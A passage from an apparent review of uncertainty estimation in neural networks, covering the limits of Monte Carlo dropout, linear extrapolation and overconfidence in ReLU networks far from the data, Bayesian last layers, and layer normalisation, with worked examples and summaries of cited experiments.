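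Two units, max(0, x + 1) and max(0, 1 − x), are enough to show the effect. Their output weights are 1, p = 0.5, and the data lie at x = −1 and x = 1. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, length-scale 1, prior variance 1 and noise-free observations at the same two points.

| x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
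| Dropout variance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Gaussian process variance | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

The dropout variance is lowest in the middle of the gap, where the Gaussian process has a local peak. Changing the network's weights does not correct this mismatch. Replacing each unit with 100 copies, each with an output weight of 0.01, divides every dropout variance in the table by 100 but does not change the curve's shape.

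Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved the convexity result for any number of inputs. A related calculation, for independent Gaussian output weights instead of dropout, had appeared in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). Since the convexity proof uses only the form of q, a better optimiser, regulariser or prior cannot remove the restriction. Convexity means that the variance anywhere in the convex hull of the training points is at most the largest variance at a training point. The Gaussian process in the first section was very uncertain at the centre of the circle of data, but such a network's variance there cannot exceed its largest value on the circle.

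In high dimensions, few new inputs fall inside the hull, so the theorem applies directly to few of them. Foong and colleagues consider the limitation most serious for inputs with few dimensions, and give data spread over space and time as an example. A map with an unsampled region between two well-sampled ones is such a case if the network takes coordinates as inputs.

Exact Bayesian inference for a straight-line model also produces a convex variance, so convexity alone doesn't show that an approximation is wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference gives for a ReLU network. They placed two clusters of points in a plane and computed the posterior of a network with 50 hidden units by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow simulation method that serves as a reference for exact inference. They also computed the posterior of the matching infinite-width Gaussian process. The two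 posteriors were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Monte Carlo dropout was as confident between the clusters as at the data, so its overconfidence came from the approximation and not from the network or its prior.

### Deeper networks

In principle, a second hidden layer removes the restriction. Foong and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and dropout can match any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. The result holds for any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1.

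Depth helps because it lets dropout add variance in the gap between the clusters, as a rough construction shows. A unit in the second layer can have an output a(x) that peaks in the gap, because the first layer can build almost any shape. If the first layer contains many copies of each of its units, dropout there barely changes a(x). If the second layer has two such units, with output weights w and −w, their contributions cancel in the mean. Dropping them independently still adds 2p(1 − p)w²a(x)² to the variance, and this term peaks in the gap.

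The theorem assumes that inputs are never dropped. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation puts dropout before every weight matrix, including the first. Foong and colleagues showed that the theorem fails for that version at every depth, because the variance cannot be small at both of two points whose predicted means differ substantially. A network that fits a steep trend accurately would therefore have large uncertainty somewhere along it.

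Training may not find a suitable network even when one exists. Foong and colleagues trained dropout networks of increasing depth on the two clusters and compared their standard deviations with those of the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along the line joining the clusters. The dropout error bars were often about ten times too narrow between the clusters and somewhat too wide at them. Adding layers did not fix this. In another experiment, they started with deep networks whose variance already had the right peak in the gap. Further training on the variational objective removed the peak, so the objective is at least part of the cause.

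They also measured a practical drawback using 11,934 data points, each with 14 inputs, from naval propulsion plants. Each model started with five random training points, then added 50 more one at a time, always taking the point where its variance was highest. The table gives the resulting test error, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
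| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process, points chosen by variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random points | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Dropout, points chosen by variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random points | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian process cut its error by a factor of three or more by sampling where its variance was high. The one-layer dropout network had three times as much error with this method as with random points, and the deeper ones improved by about 10 per cent at best. The dropout networks did poorly partly because their variance stayed high at clusters they had already sampled heavily, so they kept sampling them.

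### Whether the spread shrinks as data accumulate

Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, had raised this problem in 2016. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proved that if the dropout rate and the regulariser are fixed, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The training loss is an average over the examples, so duplicates do not change it or the weights that minimise it. The variance of a Gaussian process, however, shrinks with repeated measurements. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the posterior variance at a point is 0.2 after one measurement there and 0.0025 after 100.

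The formula for τ makes the problem slightly worse. If duplicating the dataset in the numerical example doubles N to 400 while λ stays at 0.0001, τ halves to 11.25, the noise variance doubles, and the total standard deviation rises from 0.33 to 0.39. To keep the same prior and noise level, one has to reduce λ in proportion to 1/N.

An appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains an even simpler case, in which d units, each on with probability p, estimate the mean of a single quantity. The fitted units are all equal, so the number of active units determines the output, and the spread is

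σ = μ √((1 − p)/(dp)),

where μ is the predicted mean. With d = 100 and p = 0.5, the spread is always 10 per cent of the mean, however many measurements there are. An average temperature of 10 degrees Celsius would have a spread of 1 degree, but the same temperature in kelvins, 283, would have a spread of 28. No posterior for an average should behave like that.

Such a spread also leads to bad decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other, and estimates their payouts with a random dropout pass each time. Each pass has some fixed chance of switching off every unit that supports the better machine, so the agent keeps choosing wrongly at a steady rate, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. With a posterior that narrows, the losses would grow only about as fast as the logarithm of that number.

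In the chapter *Deep Insights* of his doctoral thesis, Gal gave the obvious reply, that the dropout rate shouldn't be fixed. For a linear model, he showed that the optimal dropout rate under the variational objective falls as data accumulate and is zero with unlimited data, so q collapses to a single setting of the weights. He then trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10 to 10,000 noisy points from a straight line and let training adjust the dropout rates. As the dataset grew, the epistemic spread fell, and in most layers the chance of dropping a unit fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.2.

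This answers the duplication argument for people who tune the dropout rate on the variational objective, but many tune it on something else. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), which cites Gal and Ghahramani for the Bayesian reading, reports searching over dropout rates and choosing 12.5 per cent because it maximised accuracy. Choosing the rate that way does not fit the spread of the predictions to the uncertainty. Tuning on the objective can also go wrong. In one of Gal's experiments, with an assumed noise precision of 10, the objective was better at a dropout rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the network without dropout assigned a higher probability to the test data. Osband and colleagues add that tuning improves the approximation as data accumulate, but with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close the result is to exact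 inference.

### An undefined divergence

The derivation has a gap, which *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) sets out to repair. KL(q ‖ prior) is defined only if q gives zero probability to every set of weight settings that has zero probability under the prior. Dropout's q puts all its probability on a finite list of weight settings, one for each pattern of switches. A Gaussian prior gives each setting, and so the whole list, probability zero. The divergence that the argument minimises is therefore undefined.

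Gal and Ghahramani had anticipated this and replaced each point of q with a very narrow Gaussian. Gal's thesis offered another fix, restricting the prior and q to the finite set of numbers that a computer can store. Hron and colleagues proved that, after subtracting a constant that grows without bound, both fixes lead to the same objective in the limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients with respect to the weights match those of the usual dropout loss, so the training procedure does not change.

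The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so it is not a true divergence, and the resulting objective is no longer a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which Gaussian process users maximise to set the length-scale. Gal had already noticed that, with narrow enough Gaussians, optimising the dropout objective would give an enormous length-scale whatever the data. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why dropout users usually have to set values such as the length-scale by trial and error on held-out data.

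Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies each unit's output by Gaussian noise, has a different defect. Its usual prior is not a proper probability distribution and generally yields no proper posterior either. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) therefore rejects the Bayesian interpretation of Gaussian dropout. This objection does not apply to ordinary dropout with a Gaussian prior.

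### Is the result Bayesian at all?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They tested it on a problem with a known exact posterior, using noisy observations of a function that was a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped curves. Dropout on ten weights yields 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. None of them was the true one, so the true function had probability zero under the dropout posterior, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite. The divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2 for five Gaussian approximations, four with different amounts of correlation between the weights and one with none.

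The infinite score is a weaker objection than it seems, because any method that keeps a finite list of functions gets it, including an ensemble of a thousand well-trained networks. A finite list can still have a good mean and variance. Their argument about where the 1,024 functions lie is stronger. Training adjusts a single vector of ten weights, and the other functions come from setting some of those weights to zero, so their positions don't show which other functions are consistent with the data. Gal and Ghahramani had described q as highly multimodal, meaning it has many separate peaks, but Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that it has them even when the true posterior has only one.

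They propose reading dropout as a change of model. In the new model, every weight has an on/off switch with a fixed prior probability p. Bayesian inference would use the data to update beliefs about both the weights and the switches. Dropout finds one best value for the weights and keeps drawing the switches from their prior, without updating it on the data. At p = 1, this gives a single network with no spread in its predictions.

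Gal's thesis reaches a similar model by starting from a "spike and slab" prior, under which a weight row is exactly zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. The best approximation he can derive for that model also switches rows off at random, but the probability for each row depends on the data. Ordinary dropout uses one probability for all the rows of a layer, and searching over dropout rates only roughly imitates the data-dependent version. Both accounts therefore agree that ordinary dropout does not learn from the data which units to treat as uncertain.

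### What the defence can explain

Defenders can point out that variational methods as a class are known to understate uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the objective penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing places where the posterior has some. Suppose that two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best approximation with independent Gaussian weights gives each a variance of only 0.19. Le Folgoc and colleagues accept this criticism of independent-weight approximations, and Foong and colleagues proved that in one-hidden-layer networks these approximations have a restriction similar to dropout's. Narrow error bars alone therefore do not make dropout less Bayesian than other variational methods.

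But this excuse applies only to underestimated uncertainty, and even then it holds more reliably for the weights than for the predictions. In the two-weight example, the approximation reduces the variance of the sum of the weights from 3.8 to 0.38 but raises the variance of their difference from 0.2 to 0.38. Dropout's error bars in Foong's experiment were also wrong in both directions, too narrow in the gap and too wide at the data, and with a fixed dropout rate they never narrow as more data arrive. Widening every error bar by the same factor therefore can't correct them.

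The other defence concerns the kernel. Gal argues in *Deep Insights* that a model's uncertainty depends on its structure, its prior and the approximating distribution, and that the nonlinear function and the prior length-scale together set the kernel of the implied Gaussian process. For example, someone who picks a kernel derived from a neural network expects the mean not to return to zero far from the data. On this view, a dropout network with disappointing error bars may be reproducing a kernel that its user never meant to choose. Gal and Ghahramani's experiments on atmospheric carbon dioxide and a rotated digit are relevant here, as is *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025).

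Gal also reports that the choice of approximating distribution seemed to matter less than the nonlinear function and the prior, but he was comparing dropout with similar methods, such as multiplicative Gaussian noise. Foong and colleagues compared dropout with near-exact inference, using the same ReLU units and a prior chosen to give sensible functions. Near-exact inference produced the peak in uncertainty between clusters of data and dropout did not, so the kernel does not explain the missing peak, at least for predictions in that gap. Gal's argument is stronger beyond the outermost data, where the variance of a one-layer dropout network follows the shape of its units. It grows without limit for ReLU units, as in the table above, and levels off for tanh units.

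## What the mathematics says far from the data

Training data largely determine a model's predictions close to the training points but determine very little beyond the outermost ones, because functions that agree on the data can differ greatly there. For example, sin x and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!, differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π but soon separate outside that interval.

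| x | π | 4 | 5 | 2π | 3π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sin x | 0 | −0.76 | −0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Taylor polynomial | 0.007 | −0.66 | 0.09 | 11.9 | 796 |

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a limit on how reliably such a pair of functions can be told apart using data from inside the interval. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two functions over the training inputs, and let n measurements carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Any rule for choosing between the functions is then right with probability at most Φ(√n ε/(2σ)) for at least one of them, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This limit also applies to cross-validation, because the data it holds back for checking come from the same measurements.

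For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015 if the inputs are spread evenly. With 1,000 measurements and a noise level of 0.1, the best possible chance of identifying the right function is 59 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. Reaching 95 per cent would take more than 50,000 measurements. But a single measurement at 2π would be enough to tell them apart, because the functions differ there by 119 times the noise.

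Noise-free data distinguish the two functions, but this did not help an ordinary network extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues trained one with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on exact values of sin x between −π and π. They defined error as the average miss divided by the average size of the true function, so predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 100 per cent. The network's error was 0.3 per cent inside the interval and 155.9 per cent between π and 3π. When they trained it on the polynomial instead, its error outside the interval was 100.5 per cent against the polynomial and 154.3 per cent against the sine. The network seems to have continued both functions in much the same way, and wrongly.

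Giving the network sin x and cos x as inputs, in place of x, cut its error outside the interval to 0.3 per cent. These features repeat as x grows, so an input beyond π produces values that the training data already covered. This works only if the true function also repeats. Measured against the polynomial, the same network's error was 99.8 per cent. TimesFM, a model pretrained on many time series, has a similar bias. It continued the polynomial's values as something close to a sine, with an error of 9.5 per cent against the sine and 99.8 per cent against the polynomial.

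### Why ReLU networks end in straight lines

As long as no unit switches on or off, a ReLU network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine in each.

Suppose we start at the origin and move in a fixed direction. Each region is convex, so a path that leaves a region never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). From there on, the output changes linearly with distance from the origin.

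The two-unit network max(0, x + 1) + max(0, 1 − x) is constant at 2 between −1 and 1. Beyond 1 the second unit is off and the output is x + 1, but that slope cannot be inferred from the values between −1 and 1. Extrapolation also fails on a curved target, even if the slope at the edge of the data is exactly right. A network that has learned x² up to x = 3 and continues with slope 6 predicts 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The error grows as the square of the distance from the last data point.

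More data inside the training range do not improve extrapolation. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 12 ReLU units on between 5 and 150 samples of x². As the number of samples grew, the error fell by a factor of about eight, while the number of breakpoints the networks used rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement therefore came from placing the breakpoints better, and there are no data beyond the last sample to guide their placement.

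The argument from regions concerns what a ReLU network can represent, and Rocha and colleagues distinguish it from a result by Xu and colleagues on what gradient descent produces. Xu and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to prove that trained ReLU networks converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. Far from the data, such networks can match a linear target if the training data are diverse enough, but will fail on most others.

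The tangent kernel of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases shows why, because it equals the product of the two inputs' lengths and a function of the angle between them. Moving a test input t times as far from the origin along a ray multiplies its kernel value with every training input by t, and so multiplies the average prediction by t. In this case the straight line begins at the origin, and the training data determine only its slope.

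Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. A tanh network levels off because each of its units does, and Aguilar's tanh network did so while missing the sine completely. The GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, flattens out on one side and rises in a nearly straight line on the other, but the GELU network that Rocha and colleagues measured diverged on both sides, presumably because a network contains units facing each way.

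### Confidence along a ray

Linear extrapolation is more harmful in a classifier because it can make the network more confident farther from the data. A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, if the leading score exceeds the other by g, the leading class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). If g = 0.5t at distance t along a ray, this probability is 0.62 at t = 1 and 0.993 at t = 10.

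Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every direction. In the last region, each class's score is a straight line in t. The class with the largest slope gains a lead that grows in proportion to t, so its probability tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in that region. Hein and colleagues note that an ordinarily trained network would hardly ever violate this condition.

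Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. With a constant of 2, the gap in the example becomes 0.25t, so confidence reaches 0.993 at t = 20 instead of t = 10, but it still approaches 1 as t grows.

Hein and colleagues also proved a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, which use the bump-shaped units that Williams studied. Far from every bump's centre, all the scores are nearly zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal. Suppose there are two classes, each unit's response at distance r from its centre is exp(−r²), and the absolute differences between the two classes' weights sum to 10. By their formula, confidence is then within 0.01 of one half for any input more than 2.5 from every training point.

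These results describe behavior at unlimited distances from the data, but many inputs are bounded. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Rainfall and elevation are bounded too, but a network trained on lowland sites can easily be applied at elevations ten times the highest in its training data, and the region where its output follows a straight line may begin close to the edge of that data.

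### A Gaussian process with the same fault

Replacing the network by the Gaussian process that it approaches at infinite width does not remove the problem. Consider the zero-bias ReLU kernel, which is the arc-cosine correlation from the section on wide networks multiplied by the lengths of the two inputs. Suppose there is one noise-free observation y at x, and let k stand for k(x, x). Then the covariance between the outputs at x and 10x is 10k, and the prior variance at 10x is 100k. The posterior formulas give

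mean = (10k/k) y = 10y

variance = 100k − (10k)²/k = 0.

The model predicts ten times the observed value at an input ten times as far from the origin, with no uncertainty. This is exact Bayesian inference with a valid Gaussian process. With the squared-exponential kernel, as in the one-point example, the mean and variance instead return to their prior values far from the data.

Slightly off the ray, the ReLU process is less extreme. If y = 1 and the prior standard deviation at x is 1, then at an input ten times as long and 10 degrees away in direction, the mean is 9.85 and the standard deviation is 1.7. At 90 degrees, the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 9.5, almost the prior value of 10. In this model, the standard deviation depends on the angle to the data and is proportional to the input's length.

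Adding biases softens the result. With one input dimension, weights and biases of variance 1, and a single observation y = 1 at x = 1, the posterior at x = 10 has a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4. The prior standard deviation was already 7.2 at x = 10, compared with 1.4 at x = 1, so the error bar is wide mainly because the point is far from the origin. A point far from the data but close to the origin does not get this extra uncertainty.

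### Exact Bayesian networks as detectors

Many researchers have hoped that Bayesian networks would recognise unfamiliar inputs, since plausible networks should disagree about them. Poor results could always be blamed on approximations such as dropout. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) ruled out that explanation in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* by using infinitely wide networks, whose posterior can be computed exactly.

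Their explanation of why the squared-exponential kernel works well starts from the variance formula, which one can write as

v(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ),

where the βᵢ(x) are numbers that depend on the data and on x. For the squared-exponential kernel, the first term is the same everywhere. The second is a sum of bumps centred on the training points, much like the sum that statisticians use to estimate the density of a sample. So the variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. The ReLU kernel has neither property, since its prior variance changes from place to place and its value for a pair of points does not track the distance between them.

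In one test, 50 training points lay in two rings around the origin, one with radii from 3 to 4 and the other from 8 to 9. Only the squared-exponential kernel showed clear uncertainty in the central hole and in the band between the rings. The infinitely wide ReLU network and finite ReLU networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not. The central hole is like the one in the first section's circle of data, but here the ReLU kernel fails to show clear uncertainty at the centre.

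This seems to conflict with Foong and colleagues' earlier finding that near-exact inference in a ReLU network gave high uncertainty between two clusters. However, the priors differed, and the prior can matter a great deal. In a longer study, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) fitted the same network to the same data with two prior variances for the weights. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data were very different.

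D'Angelo and Henning also tested handwritten digits, using exact inference for an infinitely wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 images of two digits. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher posterior standard deviation than the least uncertain picture of clothing. The two ranges therefore overlap, and no threshold on the uncertainty could accept every digit and reject every item of clothing. Comparing these extremes does not show how often clothing receives a lower uncertainty than digits.

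The difficulty also arises in models other than networks. D'Angelo and Henning describe a model with two candidate functions that differ at every input. Once the data have ruled out one, no uncertainty remains about the function anywhere, including far from the data. As with the straight-line kernel in the first section, that certainty is justified only if the true function is among the candidates.

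Changing the hidden units of a wide network can make its uncertainty follow the data more closely. For a single hidden layer of cosine units, the limiting kernel is a squared-exponential kernel plus a constant and a term that fades quickly away from the origin. D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of such networks followed the data closely in two dimensions, but they expect the link between variance and data density to deteriorate badly as the number of input dimensions grows.

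A kernel whose uncertainty grows away from the data can also be less accurate. In one comparison on regularly repeating data, a periodic kernel had about half the squared error of a squared-exponential kernel on held-out data, 0.014 against 0.029, and a higher marginal likelihood. But the periodic kernel's uncertainty did not rise outside the observed range, because data from within that range are enough to predict a function known to be periodic. This confidence would be correct for the sine. If the data had come from the Taylor polynomial, the periodic kernel would have fitted them almost as well, but its prediction at 2π would have been wrong despite its low uncertainty.

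### Limiting confidence with a Bayesian last layer

A more modest aim is to stop a classifier's confidence from reaching 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the last-layer weights of a trained network with a Gaussian distribution and keeps the other layers fixed. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, and its covariance Σ comes from the curvature of the loss. The method takes little computation.

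Let φ be the outputs of the last hidden layer at some input, and μ the trained weights. The score gap then has mean m = μ · φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. Averaging the probability over this Gaussian gives, to a good approximation, the confidence of an ordinary classifier whose gap is

z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

Far along a ray, φ and m grow in proportion to distance and v grows as the square of the distance, so z approaches a constant. Because |m| is at most |μ||φ| and v is at least λ|φ|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, |z| is less than |μ|/√(πλ/8) at any distance. Since z has the same sign as m, both give the same predicted class.

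If the gap of 0.5t also has a standard deviation of 0.5t, the resulting confidence is in the second row of the table.

| Distance t | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.62 | 0.993 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| With extra variance 0.01t³ | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The Bayesian last layer caps the confidence at 0.83, which is still high for an input the model has no information about. The bound is more useful when Σ is larger. Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks, each with two classes that are hard to tell apart. For the far-away inputs, they used images of random noise with the pixel values multiplied by 100. The table shows the average confidence in per cent, where 50 is the ideal for noise.

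| Two classes from | Real images, ordinary | Real images, Bayesian | Noise, ordinary | Noise, Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 50.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

The improvement on noise is large, but confidence on real images also fell by around 20 points or more. Part of the improvement may come from the prior variance of the weights, which was chosen to give confident predictions on held-out real images and uncertain ones on uniform noise, the same kind of input that was scaled up for the test. The theorem covers only two classes. With all ten digits and noise scaled by 2,000, average confidence with the Bayesian last layer was still 99.9 per cent, although the method worked well on the three other multi-class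 tasks.

In a follow-up the same year, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi and colleagues trace the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond the last breakpoint no more units switch on, so the variance can grow only as the square of the distance. If there were infinitely many units, with breakpoints spread evenly from 0 outwards and independent random weights, then at distance t a unit with its breakpoint at c would output t − c and contribute variance proportional to (t − c)². Integrating over c from 0 to t gives t³/3, so the variance would grow as the cube of the distance.

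This is a Gaussian process with a cubic spline kernel, and Kristiadi and colleagues add it to a trained Bayesian network. Its variance is negligible near the origin, where they place the data, so it barely affects predictions there. Far away, the denominator of z grows faster than the numerator, and confidence falls towards an even split, as in the last row of the first table above. In that example confidence falls slowly and is still 0.67 at a distance of 100. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar result without Bayesian inference by adding a class whose probability dominates far from the data.

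All these methods correct the stated confidence. The predicted class far from the data is still whatever the straight lines dictate.

### One layer of normalisation

A different approach changes the predictions themselves. Layer normalisation, which many modern networks apply between layers, takes one layer's outputs for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides them by their standard deviation. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such step changes how wide networks extrapolate.

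Ziomek and colleagues study infinitely wide networks, trained to convergence and averaged over random starts, so the prediction is the Gaussian process mean g(x)ᵀT⁻¹y with the neural tangent kernel Θ. Their first theorem says that without layer normalisation, some finite datasets produce predictions that grow without limit. Such a dataset can be built from any training inputs whose directions are all less than 90 degrees apart, by choosing suitable targets. They add that this angle condition will seldom hold in very high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles. Kang and colleagues saw predictions drift towards a constant in very high dimensions.

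Their second theorem says that with at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C, however large x is. The simplest case has the normalisation directly after the first layer. Making an input longer then makes all the first layer's outputs larger, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the increase. The tangent kernel depends on two inputs only through a modified cosine similarity,

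S(x, x′) = (x · x′/d + b) / √((x · x/d + b)(x′ · x′/d + b)),

where d is the number of inputs and b is the variance of the biases. For a single input and b = 1, the similarity between 1 and 10 is 0.77, between 10 and 100 it is 0.996, and between 100 and 1,000 it is 0.99996. To this kernel, all large positive inputs are practically the same point, so the prediction levels off.

A bound on the prediction follows from the bound on the kernel. Every kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, so Θ(x, x′) = ψ(x) · ψ(x′), and here the length of ψ(x) is at most √C. Let α = T⁻¹y. The average prediction is

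Σᵢ αᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) = ψ(x) · w, with w = Σᵢ αᵢ ψ(xᵢ).

The squared length of w is αᵀTα = yᵀT⁻¹y. This is at most the sum of the squared targets divided by λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of T, and for n training points that sum is at most n max|y|². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|average prediction| ≤ max|y| √(C n / λ_min).

The paper prints a different formula, n √(C max|y| / λ_min), which cannot be right. Doubling every target doubles every prediction, but the printed bound would rise by only 41 per cent. For example, if there is one training point with a target of 100, and the kernel has Θ(x, x) = C everywhere, the network predicts exactly 100 at that point. The printed bound is 10, and the corrected bound is 100. The mistake does not affect the main conclusion that a finite bound exists.

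Ziomek and colleagues call the bound a certificate of safety for critical tasks, but if C = 1, λ_min = 0.01 and there are 10,000 training points, it allows predictions up to 1,000 times the largest target. Near-duplicate training inputs make λ_min smaller, which raises this limit. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that the bound describes the worst case and may be loose on typical data.

For one finite network with layer normalisation and fixed weights, predictions are almost automatically bounded, because the normalised outputs always have the same overall length and so the later layers receive only a limited range of inputs. This argument does not limit the size of the bound. Ziomek and colleagues proved that among all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well, predictions can be arbitrarily large even with layer normalisation. The guarantee therefore depends on the random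 start and on gradient descent, and it applies strictly only at infinite width. Ziomek and colleagues extend the limit theorem of Lee and colleagues from inputs of length at most 1 to any fixed input, but the width required grows at least as fast as the square of the input's length.

Finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units were tested on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Without normalisation, the networks extended the local trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. With normalisation, wherever it was placed in the network, the predictions soon levelled off.

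In a second test, the networks predicted a measure of structural difference from nine physical and chemical features, using data on 45,730 protein structures. Ziomek and colleagues trained them on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. They report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

| | Smaller proteins, held out | Larger proteins |
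| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.61 | 0.27 |

All three models did about equally well on proteins like those in the training set, so an ordinary test with randomly held-out points would not have separated them. On larger proteins, the network without normalisation made more extreme predictions, and its errors grew fastest with size. This agrees with the theory. But bounded predictions can still be inaccurate: XGBoost did worst of all, even though its decision trees predict constants beyond the data and so are bounded too.

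The third test was to estimate people's ages from photographs. The training set contained faces from four ethnic categories, and the test set contained faces that the dataset labels "Others". With normalisation before the first hidden layer, R² was 0.68 on new faces from the training categories and 0.47 on the others. Networks without normalisation did equally well on the first group and clearly worse on the second. The theorem less obviously explains this gain, because it matters most for inputs of unusual size, and faces from another category need not produce unusually large features.

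Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded extrapolation need not be correct, and that a dataset may call for a continuing trend. In their straight-line test, the unbounded network gave the right answer. Air temperature, for example, falls by roughly 6.5 degrees Celsius per kilometre of height. If a network trained on stations up to 1,000 metres continued this trend, it would predict that a summit at 3,000 metres is about 13 degrees colder than the highest station. If its predictions levelled off at the edge of the data, it would predict the same temperature for both.

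## Small regression experiments where the right answer is known

Most of the proofs so far describe limits that real networks never reach, such as infinite width or unlimited distance from the data. Experiments on functions of one or two inputs let researchers check an ordinary network directly. Researchers choose the true function or hold back part of a measured curve, so they can compare the prediction with the truth and the uncertainty interval with the actual error at every input.

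Coverage, the share of inputs at which the interval contains the true value, is a useful summary. A well-calibrated 95 per cent interval has about 95 per cent coverage. But the average over all inputs can hide a failure. If 90 per cent of test inputs lie among the data and have 99 per cent coverage, and the other 10 per cent lie in a gap and have 50 per cent coverage, the average is still about 94 per cent. For one-dimensional functions, a plot shows where the intervals fail.

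### Carbon dioxide and a rotated digit

Gal and Ghahramani ran experiments of this kind in their 2015 paper on Monte Carlo dropout. They used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where the concentration rises from year to year and cycles with the seasons. They trained on the earlier part of the record and tested on all of it. Their networks had 4 or 5 hidden layers of 1,024 units, either ReLU or tanh, and dropped each unit with probability 0.1 or 0.2. They compared these networks with a Gaussian process that used a squared-exponential kernel.

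None of these models continued the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the data, the ReLU network with all its units switched on predicted zero, the average of the centred record, with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the same network still had a wrong mean, but its interval widened with distance from the data, as the Gaussian process's did. The interval of the tanh networks stayed bounded, as expected from units that level off. The published plot makes the tanh interval look wider than it was, because it shows eight standard deviations for that network and two for the others.

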